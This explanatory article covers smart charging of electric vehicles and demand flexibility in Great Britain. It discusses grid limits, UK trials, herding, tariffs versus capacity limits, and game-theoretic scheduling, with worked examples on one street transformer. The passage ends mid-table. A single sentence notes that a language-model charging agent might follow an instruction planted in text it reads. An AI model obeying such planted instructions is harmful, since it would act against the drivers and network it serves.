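# Coordinating electric vehicle charging and flexible electricity demand with AI agents: incentives, manipulation and safety

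## What has to be coordinated, and who does it

Coordinated charging of electric vehicles, usually called smart charging in the industry, means choosing when and how fast each car draws power, instead of letting it charge at full power as soon as the driver plugs it in. The same idea extends to home batteries, heat pumps, water heaters and anything else that can use its electricity an hour earlier or later. The ability to shift or change electricity use while still meeting the user's needs is called flexibility. Software usually makes these choices on behalf of a driver, a supplier, a fleet or the company that runs the local wires, and these parties often want different things.

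### Balance across the grid, limits on each wire

A grid stores almost no energy in its wires. Whatever customers draw at this moment, power stations have to produce at this moment, and any gap comes out of the rotation of the generators, which slow down when demand exceeds supply and speed up when supply exceeds demand. The grid's frequency (50 cycles a second in Europe, 60 in North America) follows their speed. To a first approximation it changes at the rate

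df/dt = f₀ × (supply − demand) / (2E)

where f₀ is the normal frequency and E is the energy held in the rotating machines. Take E as 150 gigawatt-seconds, an illustrative figure, and let demand on a 50-hertz grid jump by 1 GW. The frequency starts to fall by about 0.17 hertz each second. In Britain automatic relays begin cutting off customers at 48.8 hertz, so there are only seconds in which to act. About 143,000 cars that start charging together at 7 kW each would make a jump of that size.

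The system operator, which balances national or regional supply and demand, pays generators, batteries and some customers to stand ready for such gaps. In Great Britain this is the National Energy System Operator (NESO). Too much supply is also a problem. In *Surplus electricity expected on GB system this summer* (2026), NESO prepared the market for notices asking generators for more room to reduce output.

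Cables and transformers also have their own local limits. The heat produced in a conductor grows with the square of the current, so a transformer carrying 120% of its rated current produces 44% more heat in its windings than it does at its rated current. These limits apply to the power flowing through one piece of equipment at one time, so a street can overload its transformer on a night when the country has electricity to spare.

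The same thing happens on the long-distance lines. When they cannot carry power to where customers need it, NESO normally pays wind farms to turn off and gas plants to turn on, which cost £1.9 billion in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office's *Delays to electricity grid upgrades risk higher consumer bills*. Engineers call this redispatch, a grid operator's change to planned generation or demand to relieve an overloaded line. Balancing cost £2.99 billion in total in calendar 2025, and NESO's *Electricity Markets Roadmap* (2026) attributes around 60% of that to thermal constraints, meaning lines at their heat limit.

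### What makes a parked car flexible

To a scheduler, a parked car comes down to four numbers: the arrival time a, the departure time d, the energy needed E (from here on, the car's own) and the maximum charging power P. Charging takes at least E/P hours and the car stands there for d − a hours, so

slack = (d − a) − E/P.

A car that arrives at 18:00, leaves at 07:00 and needs 21 kWh from a 7 kW charger must charge for three of the thirteen hours it is parked, which leaves ten hours of slack. If the driver plans to go out again at 21:00, the slack is zero. If the slack is negative, no schedule can meet the request. Only the driver knows the departure time and the energy needed, and sometimes even the driver doesn't, so the scheduler has to ask or guess.

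Vehicle-to-grid (V2G) also lets the car send power back to the grid. The scheduler must then allow for negative charging power and keep track of how full the battery is. NESO's scenario planners, quoted in Sustainable Times' *Driving Toward Net Zero*, argue that cars could partly discharge at the evening peak and still be full by morning, because the average battery is large relative to the average week's mileage. A car-sharing scheme in the Dutch city of Utrecht has worked this way since June 2025. Its 150 two-way cars store surplus solar power and feed it back to the local network at peak demand, as UKERC's *Electric Car-sharing Scheme Shows Vehicle-to-grid Technology is Ready to Scale* (2026) describes. A shared fleet is easier to coordinate than private cars because one organisation decides for all the batteries. NESO's *Electric vehicles* acknowledges that private owners will want something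 in return, and notes that the available storage varies because not every car is always connected.

### How much flexibility there is now

The *Clean flexibility roadmap* (2025) from the UK's energy department, DESNZ, lists smart charging at 0.2 GW in 2024, 2.7 GW in 2030 and 10.1 GW in 2050, and V2G at zero in 2024, 1.2 GW in 2030 and 40.6 GW in 2050. The later numbers come from a single NESO scenario and are not a forecast. The 2050 figures explain the much-repeated claim, in NESO's *Bold and sustained action on clean energy “imperative” now and beyond 2030*, that electric vehicles will provide 51 GW at peak. Four fifths of that is V2G, which hardly exists yet.

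*Advancing the UK's EV transition in 2026* (Little, 2026) counts 1.83 million battery-electric vehicles in the UK at the end of 2025. At 7 kW each, they could draw nearly 13 GW. The 0.2 GW figure is much smaller because a car can reduce its demand only if it would otherwise be charging, and at any given moment most cars are driving, unplugged or already full. V2G partly removes this restriction, since any plugged-in car with charge to spare can deliver power, which probably accounts for much of the gap between the two 2050 figures.

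The best field numbers come from National Grid, the distribution operator that runs the local wires and transformers in the Midlands, South Wales and the South West of England. It buys flexibility where its network is short of capacity. By the end of March 2026 it had registered 309,514 devices and sites with a combined 3,064 MW, according to its *Flexibility Market Insights Report* (2026). These cover every technology, and 334 industrial and commercial sites supply 61% of the capacity. Over the year the company sent 110,056 instructions for a total of 6.5 GWh, mostly between 16:00 and 19:00. The average instruction was for 59 kWh, roughly the capacity of one car battery. Charge points delivered most of the energy and came close to the amounts requested, but delivery is measured against a baseline, an estimate of what the customer would have used without a request to change.

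At national level, NESO reports over 590 MW of active demand-side flexibility in its own markets, again from all kinds of device. The government wants 10 to 12 GW across the whole system by 2030, and NESO expects most of the growth to come from customers and suppliers responding to wholesale prices. NESO's totals do not measure charging alone, because its definition also includes generation and storage on the customer's site.

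### The parties and their quarrels

| Party | What it decides | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | When to plug in, when to leave, how much charge to request | A car that is ready on time, a low bill, little bother |
| Charge-point operator | Price and access at public or workplace chargers | Busy chargers and a margin on each kWh |
| Aggregator | Schedules for many small devices, whose combined flexibility it sells | Income from as many buyers as possible |
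| Supplier | The retail tariff and the energy it buys in advance | Customers whose use matches what it bought |
| Distribution operator | Local limits and local flexibility purchases | No overloaded equipment, at low cost |
| System operator | National balancing purchases | Balance every second, from resources it can count on |

One firm may fill several of these roles, and a supplier often acts as aggregator for its own customers.

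The aims of the driver, the supplier and the network operator often agree. Moving a car's charging from 18:00 to 02:00 saves the driver money, saves the supplier an expensive purchase and relieves the local network. But if a tariff drops at midnight, every car on the street may start charging then. This is herding, in which many devices move to the same cheap period and create a new peak. The distribution operator would like to pay some drivers to wait, but the tariff gives them a stronger reason to charge at midnight. DESNZ estimates that a driver could save £330 a year by smart charging overnight. National Grid paid £2.4 million for the flexibility it called on in 2025/26, or about £8 per registered device. This average is crude, since it includes devices that the company never called and leaves out separate payments for being available. Even so, the tariff offers drivers far more money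 than the network operator does.

The two kinds of operator can also want opposite changes in the same car's charging. On a windy night, the system operator may request turn-up (using more electricity for a set period) while the distribution operator needs turn-down (using less) because a transformer is near its limit. DESNZ's *Clean Flexibility Roadmap Update* (2026) credits NESO with better reporting of such conflicts between itself and the distribution operators, but reporting them does not determine which operator's request takes priority.

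Suppliers and independent aggregators disagree about compensation. If a supplier has bought 7 kWh for a car that would charge at 18:00, an aggregator can pause the car and sell that energy to somebody else. The supplier wants compensation because it can no longer bill its customer for the energy. The aggregator argues that paying it would take away the profit that makes flexibility worth offering. British aggregators have been able to trade in the wholesale market since 2024, and the rules are still changing. DESNZ reports that a working group of government and the energy regulator, Ofgem, has identified compensation as an immediate issue, along with duplicate claims over one device or meter and supply contracts that may stop business customers from working with an aggregator. Duplicate claims create a physical problem as well as a financial one, because if two companies each sell the same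 7 kW reduction, their buyers plan on a total of 14 kW but the grid gets only 7 kW.

Aggregators also complain that the system operator's control room sometimes passes over available offers that it should have used on cost. The industry tracks how often this happens as the "skip rate". For batteries, the rate fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% a year later, according to DESNZ, but flexible demand saw no similar progress. The control room may have sound operational reasons for preferring one large battery to ten thousand cars, but an aggregator earns nothing from cars that aren't used.

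Conflicts can arise even within one company. National Grid Electricity Distribution's *Distribution Flexibility Services Procurement Report* (2026) describes a firm that is both the network operator, which builds cables and transformers, and the distribution system operator, a functionally separate body that buys flexibility that can delay this construction.

Drivers also have a reason to say they need the car at five when seven would do. The earlier deadline gets them priority and peace of mind for free, but it takes away flexibility that other cars could have used. A truthful mechanism removes this incentive by setting rules for allocation and payment under which no agent gains by misreporting its needs, whatever the others report.

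### Steering agents that have goals of their own

Incentive engineering means designing payments, charges and rules so that self-interested agents produce the outcome the designer wants. The term is used in computer science research on games with taxes. *Incentive engineering for Boolean games* (Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues, 2013) describes games in which each player has yes-or-no choices, a cost for each choice, and a goal that may depend on what others choose. An outside "principal" can add taxes to the choices.

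Their opening example has two players. Player 1 needs q to be true. Player 2 controls both q and r, and needs only one of them to be true. Making q true costs player 2 10 units, while making r true is free, so player 2 picks r and player 1 does not reach its goal. If the principal puts a tax of 11 on r, q becomes the cheaper way for player 2 to reach its goal, and both players succeed.

Both outcomes, with and without the tax, are Nash equilibria: sets of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. In symbols, with sᵢ for agent i's choice, s₋ᵢ for everyone else's and uᵢ for its payoff, the condition is

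uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative sᵢ′.

The definition guarantees only stability. Without the tax, for example, player 1 loses and cannot prevent it. Wooldridge and colleagues therefore distinguish weak implementation, where the principal's aim holds in at least one equilibrium, from strong implementation, where at least one equilibrium exists and the aim holds in all of them. Designers of charging tariffs should want strong implementation, because cars may otherwise settle into a stable pattern that overloads the transformer.

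Two of the model's assumptions limit how far its results apply to charging. First, it assumes that agents will never give up their goals to avoid a tax, however high. A tax can therefore move a commuter's charging to another hour but can't persuade the commuter to leave with too little in the battery. That seems right for the commuter but too strict for someone with a half-full battery who would happily take £5 to wait until tomorrow. Second, the model assumes that the principal already knows what the agents want, so it offers no protection against drivers who misreport their needs.

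Because charging happens every night, the designer can base incentives on past behaviour. In *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games*, Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2023) extended the model to play that never ends, in which each agent cares first about its goal and then about its average cost. They compared static taxes, which depend only on the current state and actions, with dynamic taxes, which may also depend on what happened before. They proved that dynamic taxes can achieve some outcomes that static taxes cannot. A network fee that rises for a fleet after it has broken its limit would be a dynamic tax. These theorems assume idealised players, so trials are needed to find out whether real drivers or software behave the same way.

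### Three kinds of software agent

"AI agent" can mean very different programs, and evidence about one is weak evidence about another.

An optimiser computes a schedule that minimises a stated quantity, such as cost, within stated constraints, such as a departure time or a transformer limit. Anyone can check the schedule against each constraint. The schedule goes wrong mainly when the problem is described incorrectly, for example because a driver leaves earlier than the stated departure time.

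A learned controller is trained to turn observations, such as the price, the hour and the battery level, directly into an action, without solving an explicit description of the problem each time it decides. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, developers train several controllers by trial and error while each affects the others' results. A learned controller can pick up patterns that nobody wrote down, but it can also fail in conditions that were absent from its training.

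A language-model agent is a large language model that plans and acts through software tools. It can turn a message such as "airport run tomorrow, need to be off by five" into a deadline and pass that to an optimiser. It can also misread the message, or follow an instruction that someone has planted in the text it reads. Real products may combine all three, and then it matters which part has final control over the charger.

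These distinctions seldom appear in announcements. In June 2026 UKRI, Britain's research funder, opened a £25 million competition for what DESNZ calls "AI and digital solutions" that increase flexibility, a description that could cover any of the three.

### Ten cars and one transformer

Consider a single street transformer with a limit of 80 kW, over four one-hour slots in the night. The homes on the street already use some of that capacity:

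| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other demand (kW) | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Transformer limit (kW) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Ten cars stand plugged in for all four hours. Each needs 14 kWh before the end of slot 4 and can draw at most 7 kW, and none can send power back. Write xᵢₜ for the power that car i draws in slot t, and Dₜ for the other demand in that slot. Because every slot lasts one hour, kilowatts and kilowatt-hours have the same numerical value, and a schedule is acceptable if it meets three conditions:

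- 0 ≤ xᵢₜ ≤ 7 for every car and slot
- xᵢ₁ + xᵢ₂ + xᵢ₃ + xᵢ₄ = 14 for every car
- Dₜ + x₁ₜ + x₂ₜ + … + x₁₀,ₜ ≤ 80 for every slot

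## Choosing between prices, direct control and capacity limits

The ten cars need 140 kWh in total. After supplying the homes, the transformer has 30, 50, 60 and 40 kW to spare in the four slots, or 180 kWh altogether, so the street can charge every car and stay within the limit. In one workable schedule, three cars charge in slot 1, six in slot 2, seven in slot 3 and four in slot 4, all at full power, and the transformer carries 71, 72, 69 and 68 kW. Getting ten drivers, and the companies that manage their cars, to arrive at a schedule like this is difficult, and someone has to send them a signal to coordinate their charging.

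### Four kinds of signal

A time-of-use price sets cheap and expensive hours in advance and keeps them for months. A dynamic price changes from day to day, often every half-hour, usually with the wholesale cost of electricity. NESO gives the Go tariff from the British supplier Octopus Energy as an example of static time-of-use pricing, and the same supplier's Agile tariff as an example of dynamic pricing.

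Under direct dispatch, the driver states when the car must be ready and an aggregator's software switches the charger on and off. The charging company ev.energy (2021) says its service works this way, with customers entering a ready-by time in an app and an algorithm looking for the cheapest way to meet it. A capacity limit restricts the total power that a group of cars or homes may draw, and whoever manages the group decides which car waits to charge.

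| Signal | Information needed | Driver's autonomy | Predictability for the network | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-of-use price | Typical daily demand, nothing about individual cars | Full, at a price | Good for the hour of the response, poor for its size | Driver, for charging at the wrong hour; distribution operator, for any overload |
| Dynamic price | A fresh forecast each day, and a guess at how cars will respond | Full on paper, though few people follow 48 prices a day by hand | Poor until the operator has seen how each company's software reacts | Driver or supplier, for price swings; distribution operator, for a wrong guess |
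| Direct dispatch | Each car's arrival, departure, energy need and maximum power | Driver sets the deadline and can usually override | High if deadlines are true and overrides rare | Aggregator, for late cars and undelivered flexibility |
| Capacity limit | Spare capacity on each transformer, and a rule for sharing it | Depends on how the manager shares out the limit | High for the total, if the manager complies | Aggregator or supplier, for fitting inside; distribution operator, if it sets the limit too high |

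Direct control of electricity demand predates the electric car boom. The distribution operator SSEN has for decades used longwave radio to control storage heaters in northern Scotland and move their demand into the night, according to *Innovative demand management for Net Zero networks* by the British innovation centre Energy Systems Catapult. This worked well for the network but limited participating households' choice of suppliers and tariffs, and SSEN has committed to phasing it out.

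Setting prices or limits that vary by street requires street-level network data, which distribution operators have traditionally had little of. According to SSEN's *Network Innovation Allowance Summary Report* (2025), the company now publishes real-time data from more than 5,000 local substations, and a data scientist at the software firm KrakenFlex uses it to forecast load and calculate a dynamic grid tariff. In the same report, SSEN warns that local flexibility might be needed at thousands of sites, which may require entirely new systems.

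### Ten cars and one cheap hour

Suppose the supplier sets its lowest prices in the slots with the least other demand, which looks sensible. Write pₜ for the price in slot t. Each car's software then minimises

pₜ₌₁xᵢ₁ + pₜ₌₂xᵢ₂ + pₜ₌₃xᵢ₃ + pₜ₌₄xᵢ₄

while delivering 14 kWh at no more than 7 kW. The cost rises in a straight line with power, so the cheapest plan is always to run at full power in the cheapest slot and then at full power in the next cheapest. For every car on the street, those are slots 3 and 2. The results, beside two alternatives:

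| Total load (kW) | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cars charge on arrival | 120 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| All cars take the two cheapest slots | 50 | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| Drivers pick two slots at random (average) | 85 | 65 | 55 | 75 |

The tariff helps by cutting the peak load from 120 to 100 kW. But the transformer is still 20 kW over its limit in slot 2 and 10 kW over in slot 3, which had the lowest load of the night until the cars shifted their charging there.

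The bottom row shows why better automation makes herding worse. Ten people choosing charging slots at random would, on average, load the transformer less heavily than ten programs that each find the cheapest one. Drivers forget, go to bed early or can't be bothered to save 10p, which spreads the load. Software picks the cheapest slot every night, even when the price difference is too small for any driver to notice. One car is too small to move the price, so no program can cut its own bill by switching slots, which makes the overload a Nash equilibrium.

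Changing the price the next night doesn't solve the problem. If the supplier makes slots 2 and 3 expensive, all ten cars move to slots 1 and 4, and the totals become 120, 30, 20 and 110 kW. If it makes all four prices equal, the load depends on how the programmers chose to break ties. A single price per kWh cannot reliably split identical cars between slots. The designer has to treat cars differently, set a higher price per kWh at higher power, or let prices and plans adjust to each other over several rounds before any car starts charging. Randomised start delays soften the jump in load at the start of a cheap period but leave most of the energy use in that period.

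Engineers call this back-and-forth overshooting "hunting". SSEN's *Demand Diversification Services* (2024) flagged "Herding and Hunting" as a possible problem after a simulation workshop, and the company's later trial of real-time signals, Dynamic Congestion Response, seems to have run into the problem. Under this scheme, aggregators and suppliers reschedule devices as network congestion changes. By June 2025, SSEN had reported that the response looked too slow and that several companies reacting at once might amplify the peak.

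A capacity limit avoids the problem of identical choices, but it can deliver too little energy if it stays the same all night. Only 30 kW is free in slot 1, so a constant limit that is safe in every slot can allow each of the ten cars at most 3 kW. Each car then gets 12 kWh in four hours, 2 kWh less than it needs. Limits of 3, 5, 6 and 4 kW in the successive slots would allow each car 18 kWh, which is more than enough.

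Dividing the limit between companies reduces flexibility somewhat. Suppose two aggregators manage five cars each, and each gets half the spare capacity, which is 15, 25, 30 and 20 kW over four slots. Both can serve their customers if all the cars stay until morning. But if four of one company's cars must leave after slot 2, they need 28 kW in each of the first two slots, and the company may draw only 15 and 25 kW. The transformer could carry all four if the other aggregator waited, but no one would find this out unless the companies traded their shares or the operator knew the departure times.

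### The peak at one in the morning

Field data show the same pattern. UK Power Networks' *Shift* describes a project that ran from 2019 to 2021 in London, the South East and the East of England, where the company runs the distribution network. More than 2,500 households moved their charging during year-long trials with Octopus Energy and the software firms ev.energy and Kaluza. Their cars needed to charge for only 20% of the time they were plugged in at home, which left plenty of room to change when they charged.

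UK Power Networks found that smart charging cut the cars' demand in the evening peak by an average of 79%. The response was steadier with ongoing incentives. The median daily reduction between 18:00 and 21:00 was 82% where drivers had them and 65% where they did not. Drivers used smart charging for 85% of sessions, and most rarely or never pressed the "boost" button that overrides the schedule. Even so, the trade outlet Transport and Energy (2021) reported that boosting accounted for between 6% and 30% of charging energy, depending on the product and the customer. An aggregator selling direct dispatch has to allow for that range, which is wide enough that it could miss the reduction it promised the network.

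The Shift trial also produced a new peak overnight. More than 80% of surveyed customers on the tariff Octopus designed for the trial ran other appliances in the cheap hours, as well as charging their cars. UK Power Networks argued that such secondary peaks were no reason to give up smart charging, because better measurement and new market products could prevent them in most places.

In a later study, *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs* (2025), Samende, Akshaya and colleagues examined how large the overnight peak could become, as part of a project led by SSEN. They recruited 96 homes with electric cars, typically on tariffs like Octopus Go, with cheap electricity from 23:30 to 05:30. Software from ev.energy scheduled each car's charging to suit its owner's tariff, without any information about the local network. In the terms used earlier, these agents were optimisers, and none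 used a learned controller or language model.

The charging data came from real homes, but these were scattered across the country and did not share a transformer. The researchers fed the data into a simulator and placed the cars on two modelled networks, a semi-urban one with 120 households and an urban one with 205, so all the overloads were simulated. They raised EV penetration, the share of homes with an electric car, from 10% to 80%, tried two transformer sizes on each network, and put the cars near the transformer, far from it or at random.

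When 10% to 20% of homes had an electric car, the cars made little difference. Above that, a distinct peak formed near 01:00, when the aggregator's price signal was lowest. This peak roughly matched the evening peak at shares of 20% to 30% and exceeded it at about 30%. At its largest, presumably at the highest share tested (80%), it was 2.4 times the evening peak on the semi-urban network with the smaller transformer and 4 times in the other three cases. The simulations also showed voltage dips in the early morning and a growing imbalance between the three phases of the supply.

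The 30% threshold held in every configuration, but this only partly supports Samende and colleagues' suggestion that the problem could be universal. Every configuration used charging data from the same 96 homes and one aggregator, and the penetration levels appear to rise in steps of ten points, which would hide small differences. At 80% penetration the urban network has 164 electric cars, so the simulation must have reused or scaled up some of the data. The finding that the cars' position on the street hardly affects the peak is almost inevitable, because a transformer carries the total load wherever it arises. The study does establish that enough real cars charge at the same time, under commercial software and ordinary tariffs, to overload a plausible network, though the exact threshold will depend on the street.

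### Adding a network price

When cars follow a price that contains no local information, the distribution operator could add a price of its own. UK Power Networks tried this in Shift 2.0, which ended in 2024. By then the cheap hours had begun to move. Smart Energy International's *UK smart charging trial tests use of dynamic pricing* (2024) reports that in April 2024 wind power made wholesale electricity cheap in the early evening, and cars on the Intelligent Octopus Go tariff started charging then, when local networks are usually busiest. This is worse for a street transformer than a peak at 01:00, because the charging adds to the demand from cooking and lighting.

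The project considered a flexibility product for local networks, a capacity-based incentive and a time-varying price. After industry workshops, it chose the time-varying price, which was stated in pounds per kWh and could differ in each half-hour of the day. UK Power Networks sent the prices a day ahead to Octopus Energy and ev.energy, whose software combined them with wholesale prices and other information.

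The price could reduce charging in peak periods by up to 35%, according to UK Power Networks' summary. The company's conference slides, *Shift 2.0* (2024), say a little more cautiously that it "can potentially achieve" this. They mention about 2,000 cars and a cost that appears comparable to buying flexibility in the usual way. UK Power Networks has published a final report, but these summaries give only the maximum reduction, without an average or a margin of error. The 35% is also not directly comparable with the 79% from the original Shift trial, because the cars in Shift 2.0 were already on smart charging before the network price was introduced.

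The two companies' software responded differently because, according to the slides, it scheduled charging by different criteria. Octopus used the day-ahead wholesale price plus the distribution network charge, so an extra network price fitted directly into its calculation. ev.energy used the customer's tariff or the carbon intensity of the grid. UK Power Networks had designed the price mainly for a supplier exposed to wholesale costs, and it worked better with one algorithm than with the other. UK Power Networks had to revise the price signal several times during the two-to-three-month trial, first to fix technical faults and then to make it more effective.

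A dynamic network price can shift car charging away from a local peak, at least when the operator knows what the software responding to the price is minimising. The project identified secondary peaks as a continuing risk in low-price periods. UK Power Networks expected no benefits without a further phase to automate the pricing and scale it up.

### Paying companies to stay within a band

A capacity limit caps demand directly, so the operator does not have to guess how software will respond to a price. According to SSEN's *Future of Load Managed Areas*, the limits given to all participating companies, plus the expected demand of everyone else, must stay below the network's capacity in the area.

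In the version proposed by Samende and colleagues, the distribution operator periodically gives each aggregator an allocation based on its past demand and current network conditions. The aggregator should keep its total load between 40% and 70% of the allocation. Less than 40% counts as low demand, 70% to 100% as high, and anything above 100% as a critical overload. The lower limit helps prevent overloads because an aggregator that uses too little power in quiet hours has to fit the same energy into busier ones.

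Three payments support the band:

- a flat payment for each kWh of demand that stays below the allocation;
- a deduction when the company exceeds its allocation in a half-hour, which the operator can waive if the network is not congested;
- a reward for spreading demand more evenly than before.

SSEN's *Demand Diversification Services Allocated Capacity Detailed Design* (2024) gives an example with illustrative prices. A company's customers used at most 71 kWh in any half-hour of the previous year's data, so its allocation is an average of 142 kW. The company earns 1p for each kWh they use within the allocation and loses 40p for each kWh above it. On a day when they use 1,855 kWh and never exceed the allocation, the company earns £18.55. On another day they use 1,894 kWh, including 39 kWh above the allocation, so £15.60 is deducted from the £18.55 and the company keeps £2.95.

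For the third payment, SSEN measures evenness with a diversification factor:

total energy in the period / (energy in the highest half-hour × number of half-hours) × 100%.

SSEN's design pays for improvement in load factor up to 80%, the maximum considered useful. This can reward an unsafe schedule if an aggregator manages only the cars and not the rest of the homes' demand. Over the four hourly slots, the cars' load factor is 140 / (70 × 4), or 50%, when all ten charge in the same two slots, and 71% under the safe schedule at the start of this section. Charging all ten at a constant 3.5 kW scores 100%, but it takes the transformer to 85 kW in slot 1. The aggregator would therefore earn more for the schedule that overloads the transformer. A supplier has less of this problem because its figures include everything its customers use. For an aggregator, the allocation should vary by slot to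 follow the spare capacity.

It is less clear whether the scheme works. Samende and colleagues promise in their abstract to demonstrate its "real-life implementation". The body of the paper describes the pricing and architecture but gives no results with the service switched on, and they leave real-time implementation to future work in their conclusion.

### When the tariff outweighs the limit

Energy Systems Catapult and its partners have since done part of that future work. Like the earlier study, their trial used real homes and a simulated network. Between December 2024 and June 2025, they sent signals to devices in 165 homes with electric cars, heat pumps or storage heaters, fed the resulting demand into a simulated substation, and adjusted the next signals if the substation looked too busy. They tested both allocated capacity and the real-time congestion scheme in live periods of one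 to five weeks, and compared the results with the gaps between those periods, when devices returned to their normal schedules.

Allocated capacity was the simpler of the two and gave predictable results. The real-time scheme was complicated to operate, and the project recommended day-ahead control for regular use. But the homes' retail tariffs largely overrode the local signals. A typical time-of-use tariff charged about 9p per kWh overnight and 33p at peak times, so moving one kWh into the cheap hours saved 24p. At SSEN's illustrative prices, a company would earn £18.55 for a whole day's compliance. That equals the saving from moving 77 kWh, about 4% of that day's energy, into the cheap hours. If the company can lose no more than this payment, a scheduler that ignored the limit would serve its customers well.

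In the last live period, the project removed this conflict for some of the electric cars, whose owners agreed to let the software schedule charging as if they were on a flat tariff. Their peak charging load fell by up to about 50%, and charging spread across the evening and night. Energy Systems Catapult takes this as proof that the controls had already been working and that the tariff had limited their effect. That is probably right, though the flat tariff and the capacity signal both applied during the test, so the 50% combines their effects. A flat tariff would also lose the national benefit of charging when wholesale electricity is cheap. The project suggests that suppliers could instead align their cheap hours with local conditions, or that network payments could rise until they compete with the tariff.

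Both remedies cost somebody money, and the trials did not settle who should carry the risk if they fail. SSEN set the companies' liabilities to zero for the trials, which probably helped recruitment. On those terms, an aggregator that exceeds its limit loses some income, and the distribution operator has to deal with an overheated transformer. SSEN also leaves open what happens if customers withdraw from a voluntary scheme after the network has come to rely on it. This problem did not arise with radio control of storage heaters, because those households could not withdraw.

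For a street like the one with ten cars, the evidence favours combining a price, a capacity limit and an aggregator. The price can guide charging towards hours when electricity is cheap nationally, and the limit, published a day ahead, can protect the transformer in each slot. The aggregator can dispatch the cars within that limit, so drivers only have to state a deadline. The payment for respecting the limit must exceed what the cars could save by breaking it. If the operator cannot afford that payment, or cannot tolerate a single breach, it needs firmer control at the charger or a larger transformer.

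## Computing charging schedules among self-interested agents

When one aggregator controls every car on a street, finding a good schedule is a routine calculation. It is harder when the cars use different companies' apps, each of which serves its own customer and keeps that customer's details private, because the apps then have to reach a schedule by exchanging messages. Around 2010, control engineers found ways to do this in a few rounds and proved that these methods work under conditions that a real street only partly meets. The agents in this research are optimisers or programs that follow fixed rules, and none of them learns or uses a language model.

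### The flattest schedule

Write Lₜ for the total load in slot t, homes and cars together. The standard objective is to

minimise L₁² + L₂² + L₃² + L₄²

while every car gets its energy within its power limit. A deadline enters as a power limit of zero once the car has left. Squaring makes busy slots count for more than quiet ones. Moving a little charging from slot s to slot t changes the sum by about 2(Lₜ − Lₛ) for each kW moved, so the sum falls whenever a car shifts charging from a busier slot to a quieter one. At the minimum, no car can make such a move.

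On the street with ten cars, the homes use 140 kWh over the four slots and the cars need another 140 kWh. Spreading the total evenly gives 70 kW in every slot, so the cars together should draw 20, 40, 50 and 30 kW. If all ten follow the same plan, each draws 2, 4, 5 and 3 kW. Other ways of dividing these totals among the cars are just as good.

| Schedule | Total load in slots 1 to 4 (kW) | Sum of squares |
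|---|---|---|
| All cars charge on arrival | 120, 100, 20, 40 | 26,400 |
| All cars take the two cheapest slots | 50, 100, 90, 40 | 22,200 |
| Every car draws a constant 3.5 kW | 85, 65, 55, 75 | 20,100 |
| Cars take turns at full power | 71, 72, 69, 68 | 19,610 |
| Optimum | 70, 70, 70, 70 | 19,600 |

Taking turns at full power is almost as good as the optimum, which is useful because some chargers can only switch on and off.

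A flat total is not always possible. If four of the cars leave after slot 2, they have to charge at full power in slots 1 and 2, which takes slot 1 to 78 kW even with no other car charging. In the best plan, the other six each draw 0, 2, 7 and 5 kW across the four slots, for totals of 78, 70, 62 and 70 kW. Slot 3 stays low because those six cars are already at full power there. The total still stays under the street's 80 kW limit, which was not possible when two aggregators each had a fixed half of the spare capacity.

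The objective does not include the transformer limit. With a single transformer and cars that only draw power, the limit can be left out because the schedule with the smallest sum of squares also has the lowest possible peak, so if that schedule exceeds the limit, every other schedule does too. A network with several branches needs further limits, because a cable can be overloaded or the voltage at a house can drop too far even when total demand is flat. Liu, Phanivong and colleagues (2017), in *Decentralized Charging Control of Electric Vehicles in Residential Distribution Networks*, added limits of this kind and tested their method on a model of a distribution network.

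### The same schedule as a game

Each car's software still minimises its own bill, as it did under the supplier's tariff, but the price pₜ in each slot now rises with the total load Lₜ. In the simplest version, pₜ = Lₜ in suitable units. A car that treats the prices as given charges in the cheapest slots it can use. The schedule is stable only when no car can move charging to a cheaper slot, which here means one with a lower total load. This is also the condition for the smallest sum of squared loads, so cars that minimise only their own bills can reach the schedule a planner would choose.

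The cars have no reason to keep to this schedule, though, or to leave it. At 70 kW in every slot, all four prices are equal, so a car pays the same whichever slots it picks.

The match also depends on each car ignoring its own effect on the price. A large fleet would not ignore it. Suppose M companies manage equal shares of the cars, and each allows for the way its own charging moves the price. The loads then settle at

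Lₜ = 70 + (Dₜ − 35) / (M + 1),

where 35 kW is the homes' average demand. With ten independent cars this gives 71.4, 69.5, 68.6 and 70.5 kW, which is close to flat. With a single company it gives 77.5, 67.5, 62.5 and 72.5 kW. The company stops short of filling the quiet slots because every extra kW there raises the price of all its other charging in the same slot. By holding back, it cuts its own bill by a little over 1% and raises the homes' bills by 2.6%, if they pay the same prices.

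The stable outcome when agents take prices as given is called a Wardrop equilibrium, as distinct from a Nash equilibrium, in which agents account for their own influence on prices. *Distributed control and game design* (Paccagnan, 2018) proves a bound on the distance between the two and proposes conditions under which every Nash equilibrium is efficient.

### Why the cars need damping

Even when a good equilibrium is known to exist, the cars still need a way to find it. The obvious procedure is for a coordinator to announce prices, collect the cars' charging plans, recalculate prices from the total planned demand and repeat, all before any car draws power.

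With undamped replies, the ten cars jump between slots as they did when the supplier changed its nightly tariff. The totals go from 50, 100, 90 and 40 kW to 120, 30, 20 and 110 kW, and every car moves back after the next announcement. The cycle repeats forever, and both patterns are unsafe for the transformer.

The cure is to make each car reluctant to change its plan by much. Let yₜ be the power that a car proposed for slot t in the previous round. Its software now minimises

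p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + α[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + (x₃ − y₃)² + (x₄ − y₄)²],

where α sets the strength of the reluctance. As long as no power limit gets in the way, the answer is

xₜ = yₜ − (pₜ − p̄) / (2α),

with p̄ for the average of the four prices. The car draws a little less in slots that cost more than average and a little more in the rest. Ten cars make the same change at once, so in each round the gap between a slot's load and 70 kW shrinks or grows by the factor 1 − 10/(2α).

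Setting α to 10 makes the factor one half. From a constant 3.5 kW per car, the totals then run as follows:

| Total load (kW) | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 85 | 65 | 55 | 75 |
| After round 1 | 77.5 | 67.5 | 62.5 | 72.5 |
| After round 2 | 73.8 | 68.8 | 66.3 | 71.3 |
| After round 3 | 71.9 | 69.4 | 68.1 | 70.6 |

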